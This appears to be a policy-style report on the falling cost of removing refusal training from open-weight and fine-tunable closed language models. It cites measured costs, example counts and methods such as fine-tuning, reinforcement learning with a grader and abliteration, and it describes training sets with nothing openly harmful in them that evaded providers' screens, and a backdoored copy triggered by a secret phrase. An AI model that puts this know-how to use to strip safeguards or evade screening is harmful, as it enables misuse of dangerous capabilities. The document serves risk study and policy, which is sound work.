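# The falling cost of removing AI safeguards, and who can now produce an unaligned frontier model

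## What an unaligned frontier model is and what has to be paid for

Safeguard removal means modifying an AI model so that it answers requests its developer trained it to refuse. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, train them to refuse requests for help with things like biological weapons or attacks on computer networks. The effect of that training is stored in the same file of numbers as everything else the model has learned, and anyone who has the file can undo it. Safeguard removal matters most for frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time, because a weak model is of little use to someone who wants to do harm, even if it refuses nothing. Who can produce an unaligned frontier model depends largely on the price, which has several parts that behave quite differently.

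### Weights, and who holds them

A language model is a very long list of numbers. Training runs huge amounts of text through the program and adjusts the numbers slightly each time, until the output is good. The finished numbers are called weights, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without anyone's permission, and can keep adjusting the numbers with the same procedures the developer used.

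An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A closed model's weights stay on its developer's machines, and people can use the model only through the developer's service. Some developers let paying customers train a closed model further through that service, which gives customers a limited ability to change it under the developer's supervision. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code, so their models are "open-weight" rather than fully "open source", but removing refusals requires only the weights.

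Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, because a hosting site can take the model down but can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outside testers found that an April update of the closed model GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

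In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. Someone who wants the best model would have to steal it, and would then be in the same position as someone who had downloaded an open one, but with a more capable model to misuse. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of such a theft.

### Three kinds of safeguard

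*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes the protections developers put on a model at different stages of its life. Three of them are relevant to removing safeguards.

Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. In the most common version, human evaluators rate the model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they rated well. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to resist them. The model still has the dangerous knowledge after this training but has learned not to reveal it.

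Outside filters are separate programs that read the user's request, the model's answer, or both, and block what looks dangerous. The provider of a closed model can also check who its customers are and ban those who misuse it.

Developers usually create gaps in a model's knowledge through data filtering, which means leaving dangerous material out of the training text. A model with such a gap may comply with a request about that material but be unable to give useful information.

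Two of these three safeguards are lost immediately once someone holds the weights. The filters were never part of the weights, so a person who runs the model on private hardware doesn't have to run them. Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) points out that customer checks and bans are lost too, because the user no longer goes through a provider.

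Refusal training is stored in a model's weights, so a freshly downloaded model still refuses, but its new owner is free to change those weights. Casper and colleagues hold that enough further training on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at most hope to make this sufficiently onerous. If they are right, the strength of refusal training in an open-weight model can be measured by how much it costs to remove.

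The longest-lasting safeguard is to leave knowledge out of the model, because the owner then has to teach the model that knowledge to remove the safeguard. Casper and colleagues report that this works well when developers filter out whole fields of science, but poorly for simple tendencies such as toxic language.

### What "unaligned" means here

In AI safety, "alignment" usually means that a system tends to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Bengio and colleagues note that the humans may be the developer, the user or society as a whole, depending on the context. The word is therefore awkward for a model whose refusals someone has removed, because the model now follows its user's intentions more closely than before but its developer's less closely.

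Here, an unaligned model is one that complies with harmful requests. It doesn't need to have goals of its own, and it may behave exactly like the original model if nobody asks it for help with a crime.

A separate worry is that AI systems will pursue harmful goals of their own. At the extreme, this leads to what Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, in which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. With an unaligned model in the sense used here, the bad intentions come from a person, and the questions are who that person is and what they can afford. Refusal tests also give no evidence about a model's goals, since a model could refuse every harmful request and still have troubling aims, or comply with all of them without having any.

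The two problems overlap in one respect. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models that researchers had trained to write insecure code went on to give malicious advice about unrelated topics. Careless removal of safeguards could therefore produce a model that also misbehaves towards the person who paid for it.

### The cost sum

The full price of an unaligned frontier model is a sum of five terms:

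total cost = obtaining the weights + removing refusals + supplying missing knowledge + running the model + skilled labour

| Term | What it covers | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the weights | Training a model, downloading one, or stealing one | Dollars |
| Removing refusals | Computing and data for the change that stops the model refusing | GPU-hours; number of training examples |
| Supplying missing knowledge | Finding and preparing what the developer left out, and training the model on it | Training examples; GPU-hours |
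| Running the model | Buying or renting machines that can hold the weights and produce answers | Dollars; GPU-hours |
| Skilled labour | The time of people who can do any of the above | Working hours |

A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI computing, and a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. For example, eight GPUs running for ten hours use 80 GPU-hours, which would cost $240 at a hypothetical rent of $3 per GPU-hour. The original units are useful alongside the dollar figures because rents change for reasons unrelated to safeguards, whereas a fall in the GPU-hours or examples needed to get the same result on the same model means the method has improved.

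The first term varies by far the most. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio and colleagues, and a group that had to train its own would first have to spend about that much. If the model is openly released, the term falls to the cost of a download. If the model is closed, the term is the cost of stealing the weights, which depends on how well the developer guards them (the research organisation RAND grades such protection in five security levels). A low figure for removing refusals can therefore mislead in both directions. It understates what a newcomer has to spend, because it leaves out the machines and the people. But for an open-weight model, it also leaves out the largest expense, training, which the developer has already paid for.

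The terms also affect one another. A bigger model is more useful but costs more to run. The third term, the missing knowledge, is zero if the developer filtered out nothing the user needs. A skilled person needs less computing because they waste fewer training runs, and using a ready-made modified copy can avoid most of the labour. A person pays for the weights, the removal and the missing knowledge once per model, but pays to run the model for as long as they use it.

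### Judging whether removal worked

It is easy to stop a model from refusing by damaging its weights until it produces only nonsense. The cost of removing safeguards is therefore meaningful only alongside how often the modified model answers harmful requests and how much of its ability it has kept.

The first measurement is the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as producing the undesirable behaviour. For a modified model, it is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers. The second is retained ability, which is the model's score on ordinary tests of knowledge or skill compared with its score before the change.

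Suppose a model answers 2% of harmful requests and scores 80% on a test of relevant skill. Two people then modify it in different ways.

| | Harmful requests answered | Skill test | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 80% | 1.6% |
| Copy A | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Copy B | 90% | 78% | 70% |

Anyone who wanted correct help would choose Copy B, because Copy A has lost half its skill, even though Copy A scores perfectly on refusals and Copy B does not. The last column follows Dombrowski and colleagues, who estimate effective dangerous capability by multiplying the rate of compliance with dangerous requests by accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge.

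If anything, the product overstates how useful Copy A would be on long tasks, where lost ability lowers the chance of success much more than it does on a quiz. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must go right, and the original model would get each step right 90% of the time if it were willing to help. Its chance of finishing would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. If the success rate on each step were halved to 45%, that chance would fall to about 1 in 3,000. This is an extreme case, because it assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them.

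Modifications that make a model more harmful can also make it less capable. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tried many settings for each way of modifying a model. When settings were chosen solely for the highest harmfulness score, one eight-billion-parameter model dropped from 59% to 18% on a broad knowledge test. The paper therefore counts a modification as successful only if harmful compliance rises and the score on that test falls by no more than a tenth of its original value. The test is a rough guide to general ability, but apparently a reasonable one. When the knowledge score fell by 10% or more, scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions each fell by at least as much in 79 to 89% of cases.

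The choice of ability test still matters, because a multiple-choice score alone can miss a decline in the quality of open answers. In Dombrowski and colleagues' experiments, the modified models kept nearly all their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biology. But when those that had been trained further answered harmless open questions, a judge model typically rated their answers 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the original's. No published test measures ability on truly dangerous questions, because a benchmark of such questions with expert answers would itself be a hazard. The ability tests use harmless questions instead, and Dombrowski and colleagues accept that their product may be too high if a model does worse on the dangerous questions than on these stand-ins.

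The attack success rate also has problems, mostly with the judge, the method used to decide whether an attack succeeded. The simplest judge is a program that searches for stock refusal phrases and counts a success whenever it finds none. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) scored one set of attacks this way and reported a 96.0% success rate. When a language model graded the replies for how specific and convincing they were, the rate for the same attacks was 2.7%. Of 50 replies examined from one model, 31 only rephrased the request. I would be wary of any very high success rate based only on the absence of refusal phrases.

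Better judges combine willingness and quality in one score. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced the best-known of these and showed that prompts which get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable. Its judge gives a refusal zero. It rates any other reply from 1 to 5 on both specificity and convincingness, adds the two ratings, subtracts 2, and divides by 8. A vague, unconvincing reply rated 1 on both therefore scores zero, the same as a refusal.

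Even good automated judges make mistakes, which can raise the measured attack success rate. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels. The best judge wrongly counted 5.8% of failed replies as successes on one dataset. At that error rate, a model that helped with nothing would still show an attack success rate of about 6%. Another judge agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time on a harder dataset, but about a third of the replies it counted as successes were failures. Only 73 of the 330 replies in that dataset were real successes, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have agreed with the human labels 78% of the time.

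The number of tries also affects the result, because many studies count a request as answered if any one of several replies passes. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when p is 1%, 90 tries give about a 60% chance of at least one success, although the model is no more compliant on any single try.

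Chouldechova and colleagues say that success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. They liken the usual failure to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Their paper is about attacks through prompts, but the same reasoning applies to modified weights. Two estimates of the cost of removing safeguards are comparable if the studies used similar requests, the same number of tries and the same judge, and allowed the same loss of ability.

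## Supervised fine-tuning: the cost of retraining a model not to refuse

Supervised fine-tuning is further training on example requests paired with the answers the trainer wants. Companies use it to give a finished model a house style or teach it a specialist task. It also removes refusals if the examples pair harmful requests with helpful answers.

### Why a little training is enough

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each point, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Fine-tuning software calculates the probability the model gave each token of an example answer, then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. Each adjustment is called a training step and is usually based on a batch of examples.

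Refusal training changes few of a model's next-token probabilities. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared two small chat models with the same models before safety training, and found that their probabilities on harmful requests differed mainly at the first few tokens of the answer. One of the chat models began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96% of the harmful test requests. The rest of the answer tends to follow from that opening, because text that starts with a refusal rarely goes on to help. This was true even of a model that had never had safety training. It gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, but to only 2% when forced to start each answer with an apology and a refusal.

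Qi and colleagues trace the problem to how developers train refusals. People who write example refusals put the refusal at the start, not halfway through a harmful answer. When the model later trains on its own answers, it nearly always refuses from the first word, so the training almost never penalises the harmful text that would have followed a different opening. This leaves the model's ability to continue a harmful answer largely unchanged.

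Someone who wants to remove refusals therefore has little to change. The same researchers trained a chat model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) on 100 harmful examples. The model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of test requests before this training, 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The training changed the first few tokens of its answers most.

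Other evidence also suggests that safety behaviour depends on a small share of a model's weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites an experiment in which deleting a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety behaviour, while deleting a similar share elsewhere left its abilities intact. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) offers a more general explanation. A model learns language and facts from an enormous amount of text, and learns to refuse from much less. When further training disturbs the weights, the model loses more of what it learned from the smaller set and drifts back towards its state before safety training. In the paper's experiments, this effect grew with the size of the model and the amount of original training text. However, the theory relies on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and the experiments did not follow models through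 their whole development.

Much of this detailed evidence comes from small models that are a few years old, and developers could in principle have made refusals deeper since. But *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) still describes deep alignment as unsolved, and experiments on much larger models give little sign that refusals have become hard to remove.

### What drives the bill

As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token the model trains on. The cost of the computing is therefore roughly:

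computing cost = 6 × parameters × tokens in the examples × passes over them ÷ operations per GPU-hour × price of a GPU-hour

Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples of 300 tokens each, or 1.5 million tokens, takes about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ operations per pass. A GPU that performs 1.5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would finish one pass in 70 minutes, which would cost $3.50 at a hypothetical $3 per hour. Doubling any one of the number of examples, passes or parameters doubles the cost.

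The original training takes much more compute because it uses much more text. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) puts the training of an earlier 65-billion-parameter model at more than 116 GPU-years. That model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly a million times as many as in the example above.

A model's size also determines how many GPUs a person has to rent at once, because the weights have to fit in the GPUs' memory. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model needs 70 to 80 gigabytes at eight bits per parameter, or at least 35 at four bits, which one large GPU can hold. By the same ratio, a trillion-parameter model at eight bits needs more than 1,000 gigabytes, or at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Many of the largest open-weight models use only a fraction of their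 parameters for any one token, which reduces the arithmetic but not the memory. A person can save more by training only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and keeping the original weights fixed.

The training examples can cost more than the training itself. People can write them by hand, reuse an existing set or pay for another model to generate them. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) reports both costs for two open-weight models whose refusals the researchers weakened as a step in a larger project. For a model with 31 billion parameters, they spent about $16 generating examples and $9 on training. For gpt-oss-120b, which has nearly four times as many parameters, they spent $5 on examples and $4 on training. The larger model was probably cheaper to train partly because it uses few of its parameters for each token.

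People who don't want to rent GPUs can use a commercial fine-tuning service, which may charge by the token. The price then depends little on how long the job takes. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trained models to behave more safely. One run on such a service took about 30 hours and cost $1.73, while a run on a different model took 12 hours and cost $17.34.

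The computing costs almost nothing for small models. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 2,500 harmful examples because its defence needed a harmful model as a component. The fine-tuning took 62 seconds on four GPUs, which costs about 20 cents at $3 per GPU-hour.

### Measurements on open-weight models

Four studies cover most of the range in model size. Lermen and colleagues retrained Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had put through extensive safety training. Its largest version was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it. Volkov, at Palisade Research, did the same with Llama 2's successor, Llama 3. Dombrowski and colleagues used one small set of examples to retrain Llama 3 models of five sizes. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (April 2026) tested a Chinese open-weight model with about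 a trillion parameters.

| Study | Parameters | Stated cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | 70 billion | Under $200, including examples; one GPU | Refusals fell from 95% to 0.6% |
| Volkov | 8 billion | Under $0.50; 5 minutes on one GPU | Answers to chemical and biological requests rose from 4% to 96% |
| Volkov | 70 billion | Under $2.50; 45 minutes on one GPU | Answers to chemical and biological requests rose from 7% to 96% |
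| Dombrowski and colleagues | 1 to 405 billion | 51 examples; no dollar figure | Compliance rose from mostly under 5% to as much as 95% |
| Kimi K2.5 evaluation | About 1 trillion | Under $500 of computing; about ten hours of work | Refusals fell from 100% to 5% |

The studies used different requests and different judges, so small differences between the results mean little.

In the Llama 2 study, the original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests and the modified one refused five. A person read all the modified model's answers to check the software that counted refusals, and the researchers reported the higher count. The modified model scored 63% on a broad knowledge test, against 62% before. The comparison with the original somewhat overstates what fine-tuning added, because on a separate set of requests, a simple change of wording cut the original models' refusals to between 35% and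 55% at no cost. Much of the benefit of the $200 fine-tuning was reliability, since users of the modified model hardly ever had to rephrase a request.

Volkov's best-known figures, one minute for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 30 minutes for the 70-billion-parameter one, are for newer methods that the paper also tried. The times in the table are for standard fine-tuning. The smaller model could also be retrained in half an hour on a free cloud service. The prices for a 70-billion-parameter model, $200 and then $2.50 less than a year later, cover different costs. Lermen and colleagues included the cost of generating their training examples. Volkov reused those roughly 5,000 examples, along with a larger, lower-quality set from another project, and counted only GPU time.

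The models mostly kept their abilities in Volkov's tests as well. The clearest exception was school mathematics, where the smaller model's score fell from 76% to 68% and the larger one's from 92% to 87%. Volkov used shortened versions of standard tests, so some of the drop could be due to chance.

Nearly all the models that Dombrowski and colleagues studied refused so consistently before fine-tuning that they looked about equally safe. After training on the same 51 examples, the larger models were much more useful to someone with bad intentions because they knew more. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Fine-tuning also reduced the quality of open-ended answers less in larger models. A developer that tests only the model it releases, with its refusals in place, would miss this difference.

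Large models take more equipment. The researchers' software could not modify the 405-billion-parameter model on their machine, which had eight high-end GPUs, so they wrote a separate program to train a compressed version.

The Kimi K2.5 result matters most for frontier models. Kimi K2.5 has about 14 times as many parameters as the largest Llama 2, but the computing cost less than $500. A person with no research budget could pay that. The ten hours of work may be a bigger obstacle, because they required someone who knew how to train a model of that size.

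### Fine-tuning through a closed model's service

A customer who pays to fine-tune a closed model uploads examples to the developer. The developer trains a private copy of the model on its own machines, and the customer can then send requests to that copy.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The model gave answers with the highest possible harm rating to 1.8% of 330 test requests before the training and 88.8% afterwards. Using 100 examples raised this only to 91.8%. Ten examples were less effective on a small open-weight Llama 2 model, where the rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0%, and 50 examples were needed to reach 80%. The finding that ten examples are enough therefore comes from one model, although ten also had a large effect on Llama 2.

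OpenAI already screened training data at the time, but as far as the researchers could tell, their examples did not set off any of its checks. Stanford HAI concluded in a policy brief on the work that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. Unlike the developer of an open model, though, the developer of a closed one can inspect the training examples, test the fine-tuned copy, or shut it down and ban the customer.

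Qi and colleagues also tested such checks on the harmful answers in their set of 100 examples. Three publicly available moderation tools each flagged at most 27% of them. GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged every example, so a much better screen was already possible. But the researchers then made ten examples with nothing openly harmful in them. None of the screens flagged these, and training GPT-3.5 Turbo on them raised its rate of harmful answers from zero to 87.3%.

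Screening also can't catch customers who weaken a model's safeguards by accident. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on an ordinary public set of harmless instructions, its rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* suggests a reason. Training on a harmless task may at first leave the parts of the weights that matter for safety alone, but the adjustments tend to curve towards those parts as training continues.

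A developer can counter some of this by adding its own safety examples to whatever the customer uploads. In the 2023 experiments, adding 100 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones reduced the rate of harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original model's 1.8%. A developer can also test the finished copy before handing it over, but the researchers trained a copy that looked nearly normal in such a test. It gave harmful answers to 4.2% of ordinary test requests, and to 63.3% when the requests contained a secret phrase.

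Providers have tightened their checks since then. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models, screens the training data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set level, then tests the trained model for harmful answers before the customer can use it. OpenAI seems to do much the same. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer quotes a message rejecting a training file as unsafe for several newer models, though GPT-3.5 still accepted it. Another customer complained in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* that OpenAI's tests had begun to reject models trained on data that had passed before, and a reply said that OpenAI had fixed the problem. Both customers described their data as harmless, so the checks may also block harmless training jobs. But in early 2025, *Illusory Safety* reported that Google's service did not block harmful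 training data for its Gemini models.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting jobs from new organisations on May 7, 2026, and from most inactive ones on July 2. Remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027, and existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. OpenAI doesn't give safety as a reason in either this timetable or its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide. The closure will end the cheapest published way to remove refusals from a leading closed model, but anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can still fine-tune it.

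### What the cost figures leave out

Most published costs cover only a successful run. The cost table in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, for instance, includes only the runs used in the final paper. Failed attempts are common because small differences in the training settings can decide whether fine-tuning succeeds. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore built an automatic search for good settings into their software, and each setting it tries adds to the cost.

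*White-Box Attacks on the Best Open-Weight Model* describes separate experiments on Kimi K2.5 that did not involve fine-tuning but give an idea of how much more a first attempt can cost than a repeat. The experimenter spent $650 and guessed that repeating the work would cost at most $150. The model had been out for only about a month, so there was little existing software to build on. If the ratio is similar for fine-tuning, a competent newcomer's first attempt could cost four or five times the published figure. That would matter little at $2.50, but it would bring the cost of fine-tuning Kimi K2.5 to a couple of thousand dollars.

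These costs also exclude salaries. Ten hours of work at a hypothetical $100 an hour would cost $1,000, twice the maximum spent on computing in the Kimi K2.5 evaluation. The hours may also understate the effort, because they don't include the time it took to acquire the skill. Volkov's paper, which used five minutes of GPU time, was the third in a series on the same subject.

The larger gap is that these results don't show whether the answers were any good. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals without checking whether the answers were correct. Volkov states that the success rate measures attempts to reply, so malware counts as a success even if it doesn't run. The general ability tests in both papers make it unlikely that the modified models were producing nonsense, but they don't establish that a model's instructions for something dangerous would work.

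Errors were common where researchers have checked. *Fool's Gold* (2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter model that had stopped refusing altogether and had no special protection against tampering. About 20% of its answers to hazardous questions (uncertainty range 12% to 30%) still contained an error that the researchers classed as fatal. A non-expert would have trouble identifying those answers.

A model that complies with every request can also lack the ability to help much. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, went well beyond removing refusals and trained the models to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. The resulting models were still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's threshold for high risk in both fields.

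## Reinforcement learning with a grader: less data, more computing

Supervised fine-tuning needs a helpful answer for every example request, and producing those answers can cost more than the training. Reinforcement learning with a grader does not need these answers, because the model writes its own. A second model, the grader, scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use this technique to improve models' mathematics and safety behaviour. In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft showed that it can also remove refusals, and that one request can be enough training data.

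### How group scoring works

The Microsoft researchers used a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics. Suppose the model is asked to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. It writes four answers, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. The grader then marks each answer out of ten for clarity and accuracy.

| Answer | Score | Difference from the average (5) | Difference ÷ standard deviation (2.24) |
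|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −3 | −1.34 |
| B | 4 | −1 | −0.45 |
| C | 6 | +1 | +0.45 |
| D | 8 | +3 | +1.34 |

Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens of D become more probable, those of C slightly more probable, and those of A and B less probable. In the next round the model writes four new answers, which will tend to be a little more like D. This method requires a grader that recognises good explanations, but doesn't require anyone to write them.

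Only the differences between scores within the group matter. Adding two points to every score would change nothing, and if all four answers got the same score, the model would learn nothing from them. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which helps preserve its other abilities.

Older versions of the technique kept an extra model in memory to estimate how good an answer was likely to be. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that comparing each answer with the others in its group makes this model unnecessary. This saves memory, but the method often needs many more answers per request.

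### Paying in computing instead of data

The cost of a run is roughly:

cost = number of answers × (cost of writing one + cost of grading one + cost of training on one)

Supervised fine-tuning requires only the last of these during training, since the answers already exist. Reinforcement learning also needs more answers, because it gets less information from each. In the usual comparison, set out in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a grader that only passes or fails an answer provides at most one bit of information, however long the answer is. An example answer provides information at every token, up to the logarithm of the number of tokens the model can choose from. With 100,000 possible tokens, that is up to about 17 bits per token, or about 5,000 bits for a 300-token example. For models that reason at length before answering, the Oxford Martin AI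 Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that reinforcement learning yields less than 0.0001 bits per generated token.

An experiment with harmless data shows how far computing can replace examples. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small model on a single algebra problem. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose from 36.0% to as much as 73.6%, the same as after training on about 1,200 problems. But the model answered the problem 1,024 times at every step, and the runs lasted well over a thousand steps, so training on one example involved generating more than a million answers.

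The model could nearly solve that problem before training began. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested this and similar shortcuts on other models and tasks, and found that they work mainly where the model is already capable. One model trained with random scores instead of correct ones still improved from 41% to 58% on a mathematics test, where it had considerable hidden ability. On logic puzzles it could hardly solve, training with random scores raised its score only from 1.5% to 10.2%, while training with correct scores raised it to 42.6%.

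Removing refusals is closer to the mathematics case, because the model can usually already write the answer it withholds. Training only has to change when the model gives that answer, which takes little information. If the developer filtered the knowledge out of the training text, a grader that rewards compliance can't put it back.

### Fifteen models and one request

In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 15 open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on a set of harmful requests from a public benchmark and another on a single request, with no answers included in either case. They describe the single request as relatively mild, with no mention of violence, illegal activity or explicit content.

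The researchers measured the attack success rate on five sets of harmful requests and how much ability the models retained on six ordinary tests, then multiplied the two averages. For comparison, they scored public copies of the same models that others had modified by abliteration, which edits the weights without further training.

| Method | All 15 models | Without the four Ministral models |
|---|---|---|
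| Reinforcement learning, full set of requests | 81% | about 83% |
| Reinforcement learning, one request | 79% | about 80% |
| Abliteration, public copies | 69% | about 80% |

The first column gives the paper's own averages. The second, recalculated from its results for each model, leaves out four Ministral models because their abliterated copies were badly damaged. Two of those copies scored about 24% on a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing would give 25%, and all four lost most of their ability at school mathematics. One also appears to be a copy of an older model than the one it was compared with. Without these four, one-request training and abliteration are level. The study shows that reinforcement learning works with almost no data, but gives little reason to think that the one-request version beats competent abliteration.

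Training on the single request also made OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answer harmful requests on many other subjects. In a test covering 44 categories of harm, it answered 13% of the requests before the training and 93% after. The training may also have changed how models represent harm. When the researchers asked one model to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9, its average rating was 7.97 before the training and 5.96 after.

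Some of the averages make the method look more effective than it is. Four of the 15 models already answered roughly 40% to 59% of harmful requests before modification, so there was less to remove. The one-request version averaged 92% on the most favourable set of requests but 59% on StrongREJECT, whose judge also scores the quality of the reply. The loss of ability also varied between models. One model's score for following instructions fell from 59% to 25%, and another's for school mathematics fell from 92% to 71%. Training on the full set of requests did much less damage in both cases.

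The researchers did not publish their code, though they may share it for legitimate research. Microsoft advises companies that adapt models for their own use to repeat safety tests after any further training. For services that let customers train closed models, screening training data for harmful answers is useless if the customer uploads only requests, and one mild request would be easy to overlook. The study didn't test whether such a service would have stopped the training in another way, such as testing the finished model.

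### What it costs

Russinovich and colleagues report neither a dollar cost nor GPU-hours. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) provides the best substitute. It reports removing refusals from three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning and, separately, by supervised fine-tuning, on the same pair of GPUs. Reinforcement learning took 1.33 to 1.83 GPU-hours and supervised fine-tuning took 1.00 to 1.83. At this size, reinforcement learning used at most a third more computing. These experiments used 4,000 requests rather than one.

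Renting GPUs cost $1.99 to $6.79 an hour from specialist companies and $6.88 to $14.24 from the largest cloud providers in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. At these prices, a successful run would cost about $3 to $26.

That includes grading, because Feng and colleagues used a small, freely available grader. Russinovich and colleagues used a commercial OpenAI model, which is billed by the token. If a run produced 10,000 answers and the grader processed 3,000 tokens for each, a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens would add $60. A good commercial grader could easily cost more than the training. Using one also gives the provider a chance to notice a customer who submits thousands of harmful texts, but the free grader also worked, so nobody has to take that risk.

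The comparison for the seven-billion-parameter model used three supervised fine-tuning runs, which differed in how much each training step changed the weights.

| Version of the model | Harmful answers (StrongREJECT requests) | School mathematics | Hazardous-knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6% | 89% | 15% |
| Supervised, gentle | 30% | 88% | 30% |
| Supervised, medium | 66% | 33% | 52% |
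| Supervised, strong | 68% | 49% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 79% | 89% | 65% |

The questions in the last column require specialised knowledge and have an openly malicious purpose, so a model scores badly if it refuses or doesn't know the answer. Supervised fine-tuning either left many refusals in place or greatly reduced the model's mathematical ability. Reinforcement learning avoided both problems, but on a second set of harmful requests it was only slightly ahead of the strongest supervised run (45% against 44%).

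The supervised training examples, which came from an existing public dataset, may also explain part of the gap. Lermen and colleagues found almost no loss of general knowledge when they fine-tuned a much larger model on examples they had generated for the purpose. A model trained to imitate poor answers will probably get worse, and reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model generates its own answers. Someone with good examples might therefore gain less from switching to reinforcement learning than the table suggests.

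Either method takes far less computing than starting from a model with no chat training and teaching it to follow instructions without teaching it to refuse. Feng and colleagues estimate that such training takes 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours, based on published training runs on models of 7 to 13 billion parameters.

### Larger models

The largest model with a published result appears to be gpt-oss-120b. As one step in a larger project, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with slight adjustments to the training the model kept its score on a difficult science test. The paper gives no separate cost for this step. For the project as a whole, the researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software, so the result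 is weak evidence of what an outsider would pay.

*Fool's Gold* lists an open-weight model that now has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 20 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. If GPU-hours rose in proportion to parameters, Feng and colleagues' figure for an eight-billion-parameter model would become about 230 GPU-hours for a trillion-parameter one, or $450 to $3,300 at the rents above. No published run confirms this estimate. It could be too high, because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. It could also be much too low, because models that reason before answering may write more than 10,000 tokens each time, and each token adds to the cost.

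Hardware is another difficulty. A straightforward set-up holds two copies of the model in memory, one to train and an unchanged one to measure how far the first has drifted. For a trillion-parameter model at eight bits per parameter, the two copies alone require at least 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and training uses additional memory.

### Defences that exploit the grader

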